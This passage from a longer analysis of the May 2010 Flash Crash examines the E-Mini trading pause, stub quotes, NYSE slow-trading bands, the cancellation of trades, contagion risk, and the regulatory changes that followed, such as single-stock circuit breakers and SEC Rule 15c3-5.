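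SPY can serve as a rough control group for the E-Mini's pause, because no exchange paused SPY. On 11 May 2010, in its earliest testimony on the crash, CME Group said that the E-Mini stopped dropping at the pause while "the cash market continued its steep decline". By 20 May the company had narrowed the claim, telling the U.S. Senate that "certain individual stocks" had continued to decline and that SPY had turned at about the same moment as the E-Mini. SPY turned without a pause, so perhaps the E-Mini could have too.

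But SPY is a poor control, because much of the selling in it came from arbitrage against the E-Mini. Once the E-Mini stopped falling, for whatever reason, arbitrageurs had less reason to keep selling SPY. This is consistent with the staffs' final report, which describes the E-Mini recovering first and SPY following shortly afterwards. However, Menkveld and Yueshen find that the arbitrage link broke down about a minute before the pause, so SPY may have been moving more independently than usual. The same buyers could also have bought both products because they thought both were cheap.

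The sell program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while the price was rising, so the pause can't have worked by removing the largest seller. At its average pace over the whole sale, the program would have sold only a little over 300 contracts during the five seconds. If the pause helped, it did so by interrupting the chain of stop orders and giving buyers time to return.

The program could sell only E-Mini contracts, so it had to wait during the pause while SPY traded freely. A more flexible seller might have kept selling the index through SPY. This seller had so few contracts to sell in five seconds that switching to SPY would hardly have undone the pause, but many flexible sellers could have moved the fall from one market to the other. The exchange now limits this kind of switching in one related market. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a related function that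 also pauses the options linked to a futures contract and keeps them paused for a few seconds after the futures reopen.

Nobody seems to have published a replay of that afternoon without the pause. The closest work is simulations of similar markets. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) simulates one hour of trading in a single asset, second by second. A program resembling the 2010 seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, and this sale alone causes the price to fall 9.2 percent and recover within minutes. The model treats a price band with a trading pause as a separate defence. However, the recovery is partly built into the model, because the simulated market includes fundamental traders, who buy when the price is well below what they think the asset is worth.

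*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates a fund selling at a rate calibrated to the real seller's, in a market a quarter of the size. Buy orders fall to almost nothing, and the price crashes and then recovers. The traders in this model are "zero-intelligence" agents, which place orders largely at random and can't adjust to volatility. The simulated price therefore recovers without any traders reconsidering during a pause. For the same reason, the model doesn't reproduce the long stretch of volatile prices that followed the real crash, so it is a poor guide to how frightened traders would have behaved.

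Lee (2011) used simulated prices with a distribution similar to that of the E-Mini between 2:30 and 3:00. The results suggest that limiting the size of traders' positions would probably have done little good on such a day, but they do not show which other measures would do better.

These models make it plausible that prices would have recovered without a pause, since prices tend to rebound after a large temporary sale once buyers find them attractive. The models don't show how much further the E-Mini would have fallen first. The order book was nearly empty and more stop orders were about to activate, so a further fall was likely. The pause probably prevented that fall, but the evidence that it caused the recovery is much weaker.

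### Why the market-wide breaker did not act

The Dow was down 272 points on the day at 2:39 p.m., according to NASDAQ's testimony to the U.S. Senate. Over the next eight minutes it lost another 723 points. By 2:56 it had recovered to 387 points below the previous close. The decline never came near the threshold for a market-wide circuit breaker. Only the 20 percent trigger was in effect at that hour, and it required a fall of more than 2,000 points.

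An hour earlier, the 10 percent trigger would have applied and the margin would have been much thinner. The exchanges set that trigger in points at the start of each quarter, and for the second quarter of 2010 it was 1,050. The Dow was down almost 1,000 points at its low, so under that trigger a further drop of about 50 would have stopped all US share trading for an hour. The E-Mini would have stopped as well, because the CME halts its index futures whenever the main share market halts.

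It is hard to say whether a one-hour halt at the bottom would have left investors better off. It would have lasted more than three times as long as the whole episode of unusual trading, which NASDAQ put at 17 minutes, and investors would have spent it looking at the worst prices of the day and wondering what had happened. But it would also have prevented the trades at absurd prices that took place in individual shares over the following minutes. The halts of October 1997 are a reason not to assume that buyers would have been waiting when it ended.

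The breaker was also poorly suited to containing much of the damage, because it followed an index of 30 large companies and the worst price collapses were in securities outside that index. The CFTC and SEC staff found that about 86 percent of all securities had lows that day less than 10 percent below their 2:40 price. The other 14 percent fell further, some to a single cent.

### Why some shares and funds kept falling

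The Dow reached its low at about 2:47, more than a minute after the E-Mini had turned, and some individual shares reached theirs later. By CME Group's measure, trading conditions worsened least in the E-Mini, more in SPY, and more still in individual shares, especially thinly traded ones. Between 2:45 and 2:50 the E-Mini's trading range shrank to as little as a fifth of SPY's. CME Group was defending its own product, but the staffs also found that some shares kept collapsing after the futures had begun to recover.

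Automatic pauses at trading firms explain a good part of this. In interviews for the staffs' final report, many firms said their systems had stopped trading when prices moved too far. Employees then had to check whether the prices were real, whether the firm had reached its limits on losses and positions, and whether its computers could handle the volume. The firms also worried that the exchanges might cancel some trades and not others. If an exchange canceled a firm's purchase of a share, the firm could be left with only the future it had sold against it.

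Some market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew entirely. Others went back to trading by hand and could cover only some of their securities. This probably helps explain why the E-Mini recovered first, because a trader returning to the futures market had one price to check, while a market maker in shares might have had hundreds.

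The pause in Chicago stopped the exchange from matching orders, so buyers and sellers waited together, but these market makers' pauses removed buyers and left the sellers. The firms' programs worked in similar ways, as Ketchum pointed out to the U.S. Senate, and many reached their limits in the same few minutes.

More retail orders than usual then reached the exchanges. On a normal day, large brokerage firms fill many small investors' orders themselves, buying the shares that customers want to sell. According to the staffs' final report, many of these firms began sending most or all such orders to the public exchanges during the crash. This spared the firms from buying shares in a collapsing market, but their customers' orders now competed with other sell orders for the few buyers left. Many of the retail orders were stop orders triggered by the fall in prices.

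Senator Jim Bunning had little sympathy for the sellers, arguing that anybody who enters a market order knows what will happen to it. Leibowitz of the New York Stock Exchange replied that the public might expect to lose a dollar on the price, but not 99 percent of it. Leibowitz cited Accenture, a large consulting company, whose shares traded at one cent at 2:47:54.

A trade at one cent requires a stub quote, a placeholder offer to buy that a market maker posts without meaning to trade. Suppose an investor's market order to sell reaches an exchange after the genuine buyers have withdrawn or used up their orders. The exchange's computer finds the best remaining offer to buy. If only a one-cent placeholder is left, the market maker buys the shares at that price, because the computer's code does not distinguish placeholders from serious offers. Without the placeholder, the order would have had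 to wait or fail.

Stub quotes allowed sales to go through at absurd prices when the order book was otherwise empty, but they did not drive buyers away and can't explain why the shares were falling. Banning them would have spared many investors a nominal loss of almost the full value of the shares they sold, and the exchanges much of the work of cancelling trades that evening.

The CFTC and SEC staff found that, among the cancelled trades they examined, about 70 percent of the sales to stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 were short sales, meaning sales of shares the seller did not own. Between 2:50 and 2:55 the figure was about 90 percent. A speculator would have no good reason to sell short at one cent, because the most they could gain is one cent a share and they would lose far more if the price recovered. Some of these sales may have been ordinary retail orders, since a broker that sells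 in the market in its own name before taking the shares from its customer can count as a short seller. Others may have come from programs that had no sensible lower limit on price.

Exchange-traded funds made up about 70 percent of the US-listed securities that fell 60 percent or more from their 2:40 p.m. price. A market maker in a fund normally hedges by trading the shares the fund holds. When the prices of those shares are unreliable, the hedge is unreliable too, so it is safer to stop quoting. Many large investors also use funds to get out of the market quickly, so sales of funds can surge just when market makers have the most reason to stop quoting.

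Almost all these funds had their main listing on NYSE Arca, the New York exchange's all-electronic affiliate, and other exchanges had stopped sending it orders. US rules allow an exchange to bypass a rival that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond, a step known as "self-help". The Chicago Board Options Exchange took this step at 2:30 and NASDAQ at about 2:37. BATS, another large exchange, followed at 2:47 or 2:49 (records differ). Leibowitz told the U.S. Senate that Arca's systems had been working properly and that nobody at the company could find out why NASDAQ had bypassed it.

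According to Leibowitz, BATS acted on a misunderstanding. It was sending orders priced outside the limits that Arca accepted, and concluded from the result that Arca had a fault. A telephone call cleared the matter up. If that account is right, Arca's protection against extreme prices led BATS to cut off a source of buyers.

The loss of access to Arca can't fully explain the collapse in fund prices. Arca was the main exchange for nearly all funds, yet bond funds generally escaped severe falls. The lost access probably did more harm to funds that investors were already rushing to sell.

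### New York's slow-trading bands as a comparison

The New York Stock Exchange's slow-trading bands paused automatic trading in shares that electronic exchanges kept trading, so we can compare prices for the same share with and without a pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, traded no lower than $56 on the New York exchange. On electronic exchanges it traded as low as $39.37, about 30 percent less. The New York exchange handled more shares than any other exchange but did not have to cancel any trades, because its bands had stopped automatic trading before orders could reach extreme prices.

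The comparison is not perfectly fair, because sellers who wanted to trade at once had to use the electronic exchanges, and prices there partly reflect that urgency. Still, the bands worked for investors who were willing to leave their orders in New York and wait for an auction, because those orders got better prices.

Rivals argued that New York had protected its own customers at everyone else's expense, because slow mode led other exchanges to bypass its quotes and send orders to markets with fewer buyers. NASDAQ acknowledged that it had done exactly this, and pointed out that even Arca had stopped routing orders to its sister exchange. CME Group offered the U.S. Senate three shares as illustrations:

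| Share | New York's slow mode began | Lowest price on any exchange | Time of that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |

Procter & Gamble and Accenture both reached their lows more than a minute after slow mode began, which is consistent with the CME's charge. The CME also cited 3M, but by the CME's own times, 3M reached its low nearly five minutes before the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it, so slow mode can't have caused that low.

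The CFTC and SEC staff reasoned that if slow mode had driven orders away from buyers, some New York-listed shares could have fallen further than the market as a whole. Some did, and NASDAQ cancelled trades in 42 shares from New York's main list, all of which had been in slow mode. But a steep fall triggers slow mode, so we would expect to find the worst-hit shares there whether the bands made the falls worse, made them better or had no effect.

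Other figures suggest that the bands do not explain the collapses in general. NASDAQ cancelled trades in 236 securities, 20 of which it listed itself. NASDAQ had declared no slow quotes in those 20, so a share could collapse without such a pause. Most of the rest were listed on Arca or another sister exchange. Only the New York exchange's main market used the bands on 6 May, so they can hardly have caused the collapse in most exchange-traded funds.

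The two exchange companies gave the senators figures that seem to contradict each other. Noll of NASDAQ said that over 87 percent of the trades NASDAQ cancelled were in "NYSE-listed securities". Leibowitz said that 85 percent of cancelled trades on all exchanges were in securities not listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Noll evidently counted securities listed on the NYSE's sister exchanges as NYSE-listed, while Leibowitz did not. Leibowitz's count is more useful here because it separates the shares that had the bands from the funds that did not.

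Leibowitz also pointed out that New York's share of trading rose by five percentage points between 2:40 and 3:00, and that its market makers took a larger part than usual. If slow mode had sent many orders elsewhere, one might expect both to have fallen. But an average over 20 minutes and thousands of stocks may not reflect what happened to Accenture in the 104 seconds between the start of slow mode and the stock's one-cent trade. The charge against slow mode remains plausible for a few dozen stocks, and nobody can settle it without a record of each order's route.

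The exchange conceded part of the point in its written testimony. It said that most of the benefit had gone to orders on its own market, and that a pause on one exchange could not stop panicked trading on the others. Chicago did not have this problem, because programs selling the E-Mini could not sell that contract anywhere else and waited out the five seconds. During New York's pause, a router with Procter & Gamble shares to sell could simply send the order to another exchange.

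## Cancelled trades and the risk of contagion after the Flash Crash

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

When the share markets closed at 4 p.m. on 6 May, prices were steady again, but the trades at absurd prices still stood. They had not yet settled, so the exchanges could cancel them before money or shares changed hands. Schapiro told the U.S. Senate that officials from all the exchanges worked out a common standard as the markets closed. For each security, the reference price was that of the last trade at or before 2:40 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled every trade between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 percent or more away from it.

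Under the standard, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities. The final report by the CFTC and SEC staffs put the total at 5.5 million shares, or fewer than 275 shares per trade. About 2 billion shares traded in the same 20 minutes, so the exchanges cancelled roughly 0.3 percent of the volume.

The staffs also found that over 98 percent of the shares traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. The remaining 2 percent could amount to nearly 40 million shares. The exchanges cancelled trades in only 5.5 million, so trades in as many as 34 million shares may have stood at prices between 10 and 60 percent away from the 2:40 price.

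The 60 percent threshold was far wider than the exchanges' usual one. For a $40 share, the usual threshold was 5 percent, so officials could normally cancel a sale at $38 or less. On 6 May they could cancel it only at $16 or less. Cliff and Northrop, in *The global financial markets*, a review for the UK government's Foresight project on computer trading, report that many people thought the choice of trades was arbitrary and the rules were made after the fact.

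A wide threshold had some justification, however, because cancelling trades is unfair to those who step in to buy. A 5 percent threshold would have cancelled the purchases of nearly everyone who bought at a steep discount and disrupted many more positions that traders had since hedged or sold.

### Who gained and who lost

Small investors' orders accounted for about half of the cancelled volume, and these investors mostly got back shares they had sold for almost nothing. Someone who had sold Accenture shares at one cent owned them again that evening, when they were worth about $40 each.

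A sale of Procter & Gamble at $39.37 was not cancelled, because that price was only about 36 percent down. On 100 shares, the seller received $1,663 less than the lowest price on the New York Stock Exchange would have brought. Investors who sold at the very worst prices therefore ended up better off than those whose prices were bad but less extreme. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15.99, just over 60 percent down, was cancelled, while a sale at $16.01 stood and cost the seller about $24 a share.

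More than a quarter of exchange-traded funds temporarily fell by over 50 percent from their 2:00 price, according to Schapiro's Senate testimony, so many sellers may have been near the cutoff for cancelling trades. One large fund company reported trades at 15 cents or less in 14 of its US share funds. Customers who sold at those prices would have had their trades cancelled, but a customer who sold at half the earlier price would not.

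The time window for cancellations excluded other sellers. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the House of Representatives*, recounted the CFTC's early finding that eight closed-end funds, which have a fixed number of shares and trade on exchanges, had fallen by 50 percent or more between 2:00 and 2:24 p.m. Investors who sold these funds before 2:40 could not have their trades cancelled under the 60 percent standard, whatever price they received.

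Buyers could lose from a cancellation even if they had done nothing wrong. In a hypothetical case, a trading firm buys 10,000 shares of a fund at $15, when the 2:40 price was $40. A few minutes later it sells them at $30, for an apparent profit of $150,000. That evening the exchanges cancel the purchase because its price was more than 60 percent below the 2:40 price. The sale was only 25 percent below, so it stands. The firm must deliver 10,000 shares it doesn't own, and if it buys them at $39, it loses $90,000.

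Cancelling share trades also exposed firms that had hedged. The Chicago exchange cancelled no futures trades, so a firm that had bought cheap shares in New York and sold E-Mini contracts against them could lose the shares but keep the contracts. It was then betting on a fall in a market that had just recovered.

According to ICI, the US fund industry's trade association, Schapiro told its members that 6 May was a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders. They made up half of the market's volume and sold more than they bought. Cancelling trades cannot have erased much of that profit, because it affected such a small part of the day's trading.

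### Whether cancellation contained the damage

The E-Mini started to recover at 2:45 and the Dow at about 2:47. Officials agreed on the 60 percent standard for cancelling trades more than an hour later, so the cancellations themselves can't have stopped the fall. They also left the total of gains and losses unchanged, because buyers gave up whatever sellers recovered.

Who bears a loss can still matter if it would bankrupt one party but not the other. The sales at very low prices posed little danger of bankruptcy. Even if every cancelled share had been worth $50 and had sold for nothing, the sellers would have lost $275 million in total, spread over more than 20,000 trades.

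The purchases at very high prices were more dangerous. Haldane (2011), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, cites the auction house Sotheby's in his speech *The race to zero*. Its shares went from $34 to $99,999.99 because that was the highest placeholder price a market maker could post. An investor who sent a market order for 100 shares, expecting to pay $3,400, would have owed almost $10 million. An order for 10,000 shares would have cost $1 billion, and a customer's broker has to pay if the customer can't. Cancelling these trades may well have saved a broker from ruin, even if there were only a handful of them.

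On the other hand, trading firms gave the prospect of cancellation as one of their reasons for holding back while prices were still falling. The firm in the example above would gain $150,000 if both its trades stood and lose $90,000 if the exchanges cancelled only the purchase. The trade is worth making on average only when the chance of the loss is below G / (G + L), where G is the gain and L is the loss. Here that threshold is 62.5 percent, so a firm willing to take the risk should have bought if it thought the loss was less likely than that.

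At a smaller discount, if the firm buys 10,000 shares at $30 and sells them at $33, it gains $30,000 when both trades stand. If only the purchase is cancelled and it has to replace the shares at $39, it loses $60,000. The firm can therefore expect a profit only if the chance of that loss is below one in three. A purchase at $30 was well past the ordinary 5 percent threshold for cancelling trades, and nobody yet knew that officials would choose 60 percent. The uncertainty therefore most discouraged firms that might have bought at moderate discounts and resold quickly, and their buying could have kept a share from falling to one cent. An investor who meant to keep the shares risked only having the discounted purchase cancelled.

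The number of firms that withdrew for this reason is unknown, because they had several other reasons to withdraw. Some suspected that the prices were false. Haldane mentions delays of up to 35 seconds in the quotes for over 1,000 shares, which would have made that suspicion reasonable. According to the staffs' report, quoted in the derivatives trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, some traders also "feared the occurrence of a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware" because so many kinds of securities fell together.

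Traders of E-Mini futures in Chicago knew in advance that a trade within six points of the market price would normally stand, and the E-Mini recovered before most shares did. That fits the idea that clear rules encourage buyers. But E-Mini trading also paused, and traders had only one price to check, so the comparison can't show how much the certainty about cancellations contributed to the recovery.

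### How far the shock spread

Falling prices spread on 6 May from futures to shares and from shares to funds. Haldane describes three channels of contagion: between shares and the derivatives based on them, between exchanges, and from one share to another. But prices can fall and recover without bankrupting any firm. A financial crisis usually requires that firms fail, or that others stop dealing with them for fear that they will fail.

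Some of the turmoil may have reached currencies. Cliff and Northrop write that exchange rates swung wildly as traders tried to hedge the sudden risk in shares. Nobody could cancel those deals afterwards, so the fortunes some people made or lost were permanent. Gensler reported that the CME's stop-order pause also took effect in two currency futures that day. But he also listed volatile currencies among the warning signs in the 20 to 30 minutes before the steep fall. Worry about Greece could have moved both shares and currencies, so it isn't clear how much the crash contributed to the currency swings.

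The Dow closed down 348 points, or 3.2 percent, having already been down 161 points at 2:00. An investor who looked only at closing prices would have seen 6 May as a bad day in a month when investors were nervous. Options markets had few disruptions, though the next day several options exchanges cancelled some of the trades made that afternoon.

Clearing houses would have been the first to notice a failing firm, since members who have lost money must pay them promptly. The CFTC and SEC staff asked them what had happened. Exchanges sent their records late because of the cancelled trades, so the clearing house for shares finished its evening's work late, while the one for options was only slightly later than usual. Because prices had swung so much, members had to provide substantially more collateral on the morning of 7 May, and all of them did so on time.

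The two clearing houses for US index futures moved the following sums that day, for all the contracts they handled:

| Clearing house | For members' customers | For members' own accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | $2.90 billion | $1.17 billion | $4.07 billion |
| ICE Clear US | $0.12 billion | $0.63 billion | $0.75 billion |

Members also made all of these payments on time. Gensler added that there were no calls during the plunge itself for extra margin, the cash or collateral that covers losses. Members therefore did not have to find money because of prices that lasted only seconds.

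A trading firm can fail before its staff notice. Haldane recounts that in 2003 a US firm became insolvent in 16 seconds after an employee switched on a program by mistake, and the firm took 47 minutes to realise it. If the Flash Crash had ruined a clearing member in the same way, the payments due by the next morning should have revealed it. A customer's failure might have stayed hidden, because the clearing member would have paid in the customer's place. Still, no major firm appears to have failed because of the crash.

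Haldane nevertheless called it "a near miss". He based that judgement mainly on how little anyone understood the new markets, and on signs that shocks were spreading further than before. The volatility of shares in the S&P 500 was about 10 percentage points higher from 2005 to 2010 than from 1990 to 2004, and the correlation between them was about 8 points higher. Haldane cautiously linked this to high-frequency trading and to the splitting of trade among many exchanges. But the later period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which would have raised both figures even without these changes.

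Haldane also gives a reason why a crash might not reverse within minutes. The range that a price is likely to cover over a period T is roughly:

R(T) = κ × σ × T^H

Here κ is a constant, σ is the volatility, and H measures how strongly price movements persist. If each movement is independent of the last, H is 0.5, and holding a share four times as long doubles the range. If H is 0.9, holding it four times as long multiplies the range by about 3.5. An investor who plans to hold for weeks then faces much more risk than a program that holds for seconds, and may stay away when the market needs buyers. This could turn a brief fall into a long one. The fall on 6 May was brief because enough investors bought within a few minutes.

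### The same fall at another time of day

The best-known argument that the crash nearly spread comes from Cliff and Northrop, who imagine prices plunging just before 4 p.m. and the market closing before they could recover. New York would have ended the day with its largest fall ever in points, all of it in the last 15 minutes and with no public explanation. Traders in Tokyo, already nervous about Greece, would have had "only one rational reaction: sell". European markets would have opened after both collapses and fallen too, which would also have damaged confidence in the euro. Cliff and Northrop conclude that the world's financial system escaped by luck.

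They offered this as a correction to Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, who worried about a crash in the morning, when European markets were open. In a March 2011 lecture, Chilton pointed out that traders arbitrage shares and futures internationally, so such a crash could have become a global event. But the same arbitrage would have carried the recovery to Europe minutes later.

A morning crash would have been more dangerous if the Dow had fallen about 50 points further and triggered the 10 percent circuit breaker. Europe would then have traded for an hour with the last US price near the day's low. Schapiro told senators that some foreign regulators had linked their trading halts to the US ones, so parts of Europe might have stopped trading as well.

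Cliff and Northrop's scenario requires the closing bell to ring during the crash. The Dow was 3.9 percent down at 2:42 p.m., reached its low at 2:47 and was back to about 4.2 percent down a minute and a half later, so the bell would have had to ring within those six or seven minutes. If the crash had been equally likely at any time in the 390-minute trading day, the chance of that would have been about one in 60. Cliff and Northrop assume that it could have come at any time, because neither the official report nor a rival analysis by Nanex named the time of day as a cause.

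They also treat the close of the share market as the end of trading, but the E-Mini trades nearly 24 hours a day. Tokyo's share market opens four hours after New York's closes, so if the E-Mini had recovered at 4:05 p.m. the way it did at 2:50, Japanese traders would have seen a price close to normal before Tokyo opened. The recovery might have been weaker, though, because arbitrage traders find it harder to trade the matching shares in the evening. Frightened investors might also have trusted New York's official closing price more than a futures price from a thin market.

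Cliff and Northrop's scenario leaves out other harm that a false closing price could have done. Mutual funds price their shares once a day from closing prices, and everyone who buys or sells that day gets that price. If it had been 5 percent too low, an investor selling shares worth $10,000 would have received $9,500, and the other investors in the fund would have kept the difference. On 6 May prices were stable again by 4 p.m., so exchange-traded funds could calculate their values as usual. The exchanges' 60 percent standard would not have corrected a false close, because the main indices never fell by as much as 10 percent.

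Margin is more serious, because a firm that can't meet a margin call may fail. Gensler put the value of all outstanding US index futures at about $360 billion. The E-Mini's low was about 5 percent below its price at 3:00. If the clearing houses had settled the day at the low, those who had bet on rising prices would have owed up to $18 billion more to those who had bet on a fall.

The clearing houses would have moved less than that, since a member's gains and losses partly cancel out before it pays. The day's actual fall of 3.2 percent implies transfers of about $11.5 billion between holders, yet the two clearing houses moved only $4.8 billion, including payments for other kinds of contracts. At the same ratio, a settlement at the low would have added no more than about $8 billion. Members would have got this money back once prices recovered and the clearing houses settled again. A sound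 firm could have failed in between only if it could not borrow the cash for a night or so, though borrowing may have been harder because the market was already worried about Greece.

The fall in the US market on 27 October 1997 was fairly similar to the late-day crash that Cliff and Northrop describe. Circuit breakers closed the market early, so prices could not recover that day. Asian share prices then fell steeply, as in their scenario. But the Dow regained more than half of its loss the next day, and no general collapse followed. The parallel is imperfect because Asia was already in a financial crisis, which had helped cause the fall in New York.

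Better evidence could come from other days when US shares fell sharply in the last few minutes of trading without news. If Tokyo tended to open in line with the E-Mini's evening price after those falls, the danger was smaller than Cliff and Northrop believed. If it followed New York's closing price, they were probably right to worry. Clearing houses could also recalculate each member's payment for 6 May at the E-Mini's low of 1056 and compare it with the cash and credit the member had that night.

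Cliff and Northrop want governments to build large simulations of the financial markets, as they do for the weather, and to use them to estimate how likely such disasters are. Haldane supports the idea. A simulation could calculate the margin payments well enough, but its prediction for Tokyo would depend on how its builders expect frightened traders to behave.

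## The rules written between the two events

The final report by the CFTC and SEC staffs appeared almost five months after the crash. Rooney noted in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* that it contained no specific policy recommendations. By then the SEC and the exchanges had already changed several rules, because some of the gaps were obvious within days. One exchange could pause trading in a share while its rivals went on trading it. Traders could not tell which trades would stand. Market makers could meet their obligations with an offer to buy at one cent.

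### Pauses in individual shares

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved single-stock circuit breakers for the shares in the S&P 500 (SEC 2010). If a share's price rose or fell by 10 percent or more within five minutes, the exchange that listed it had to pause trading for five minutes. All other US share exchanges and the markets in options and futures on that share had to pause too, according to the SEC's investor bulletin *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*. The listing exchange could extend the pause if buy and sell orders were still far out of balance. The other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes.

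The New York Stock Exchange began applying the circuit breakers to five stocks on 11 June and expected to cover the rest within a week, the Washington Examiner reported in *SEC puts in new 'circuit breaker' rules*. In September the SEC added the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and a list of exchange-traded funds. Funds had made up most of the securities that fell furthest on 6 May, so the June version would not have covered most of the worst-hit securities.

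When a pause applies to every exchange, orders can't be routed around it, as they could be with New York's slow-trading bands. Trading in Procter & Gamble, which fell about 36 percent on the electronic exchanges on 6 May, would have stopped everywhere after a fall of about 10 percent. The breakers would have done much less to limit the fall in the main indices, because most securities never traded as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price.

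The pauses applied only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. The share market opens at 9:30 and closes at 4:00, so the pauses did not cover the first 15 minutes or the last 25. Regulators left these periods out because exchanges already had special procedures for opening and closing, which a pause might disrupt. A crash just before the close, like the one Cliff and Northrop imagined, would therefore not have triggered a single-stock pause, and neither, at first, would a program that went wrong at the opening bell, as Knight's router did.

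The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2011), an order of 23 June, extended the pauses to all remaining listed shares, including those of smaller companies, from 8 August. The triggers for these shares were much wider. A share priced at $1 or more had to move 30 percent to trigger a pause, and a cheaper one 50 percent. The exchanges argued that thinly traded shares often make large moves for ordinary reasons.

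### Stub quotes

In November 2010 the SEC (2010) approved a ban on stub quotes, which took effect on 6 December. It required market makers to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price on any exchange: 8 percent for shares covered by the single-stock breakers, 20 percent for those shares near the opening and close, and 30 percent for all others. A quote could drift another 1.5 percentage points before the market maker had to replace it. The SEC reported that it had received no comments on the proposal.

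If the highest bid for a share is $40, for instance, a market maker can't bid below $36.80. An order would normally reach that bid before the price had moved the 10 percent that triggers a pause. But the band moves down with the highest bid. Once sellers have used up the bids at $36.80, a market maker may bid 8 percent lower again, at about $33.86. The ban therefore slows a collapse but relies on the pause to stop it at the second step. Near the opening and close, when there was no pause, sales could have continued at prices that fell in steps of 20 percent.

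### Which trades would stand

The cancellation rules in force on 6 May dated from October 2009, when the SEC (2009) approved them to give all share exchanges a common standard. They had left officials free to settle on 60 percent after the fact. In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that removed most of this freedom. Its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (SEC, 2010), distinguishes four situations:

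| Situation | Price from which officials measure | Distance at which they cancel |
|---|---|---|
| A share whose fall or rise triggers a single-stock pause | The price that triggered the pause | 10 percent up to $25, 5 percent from $25 to $50, 3 percent above $50 |
| One to four shares, no pause | Usually the last sale | The same, with some discretion |
| Five to 19 shares within five minutes, no pause | Generally the last sale | 10 percent |
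| 20 or more shares within five minutes, no pause | A price from before the event, at a time the exchanges agree on | 30 percent |

The SEC's press release (2010) gives a slightly different final cutoff, with 10 percent for events involving five to 20 stocks and 30 percent for events involving more than 20. The two versions differ only for events involving exactly 20 stocks.

The 30 percent rule was meant to give certainty to people who buy in a collapse. On 6 May, a firm that bought $40 shares at $30 for a quick resale, as in the earlier example, had to guess whether officials would cancel the purchase. Under the rule, they would cancel only purchases at $28 or less, so the firm would know that its trade at $30 would stand. But it could also be nearly sure of losing any purchase below $28, so it would have no reason to buy there for a quick resale. This makes a share that falls through the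 threshold more likely to keep falling.

The drawback was that more bad trades would stand than under the ordinary thresholds. Someone who sold the $40 share at $28.01 in a broad collapse would lose almost $12 a share and have no remedy. The new rule was still more generous to such sellers than the 60 percent standard of 6 May, but officials could no longer choose 10 percent for a broad event, as the old rules had allowed. A firm that made the same pricing error in 25 stocks would get less relief than a firm that made it in 15. The exchanges applied this part of the rule to Knight's trades in August 2012.

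The fund association ICI said a trader could abuse the rule by provoking a mistaken trade in one more stock, which would widen the threshold from 10 to 30 percent. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation and watch how the thresholds worked. SIFMA, an association of securities firms, objected that measuring from the price that triggered a pause roughly doubled the range in which bad trades would stand. A $40 stock would pause at $36, and a sale that still went through on another exchange would stand unless it was at $34.20 or below, 14.5 percent under the starting price. The SEC expected few such trades, and thought officials should cancel a trade only when both sides should have seen from the price that it might be a mistake.

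Four firms, including Knight Capital, wanted exchanges to correct the price of a mistaken trade instead of cancelling it. A firm that had hedged its purchase would then still own the shares. Knight also preferred general principles to fixed percentages, particularly for thinly traded shares and shares affected by news. The SEC set both ideas aside for the time being. Some uncertainty remained, because in the largest events officials still chose the time from which to take the reference price. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that the delay on 6 May came from the exchanges settling on a percentage, not from choosing this time.

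### Checks inside the broker

Pauses and cancellations deal with orders that have already reached an exchange, whereas the market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to stop bad orders before they get there. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash. It was aimed mainly at "naked" access, in which a broker let a customer send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any check. But the final version, which the SEC adopted on 3 November 2010 and explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010), also covers a broker's trading for itself.

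The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that block orders that appear erroneous or would exceed credit or capital limits the broker has set in advance. Only authorised people may use the trading systems, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

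The SEC illustrated the danger with a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice a fault, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is small and sensibly priced, so a check on price and size alone would let them all through. A check for repeated orders might catch them. A broker's $100 million limit on the running total would cut the program off in about 17 seconds, because it sends $6 million of orders a second.

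Brokers had to comply with most of the rule by 14 July 2011. The SEC later moved the deadline for the credit and capital limits to 30 November because industry groups had explained that many brokers lacked these controls and would find them complicated to build. The July deadline still applied to the check for erroneous orders. By 1 August 2012, both requirements had been compulsory for at least eight months.

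The rule made checks compulsory but did not ensure that they worked. The SEC let each broker choose its own limits and design its own controls, requiring only that they be "reasonably designed". The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had still issued no formal guidance on the rule by October 2013, when it brought its first case under it, against Knight. The rule would not have affected the 2010 sell program, because that program traded futures, which the rule doesn't cover, and its owner had intended every order it sent.

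### The advisory committee's recommendations

The SEC and the CFTC had also set up a committee of eight outside advisers within a week of the crash. They included the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Engle, former heads of both agencies, and Ketchum, who ran FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues (2011) published 14 recommendations on 18 February 2011. Its members thought buy orders could vanish and prices crash even on a day without an extraordinary event, because programs send and cancel orders so fast. They wanted rules that settle in advance what will happen, because traders withdraw when they are uncertain.

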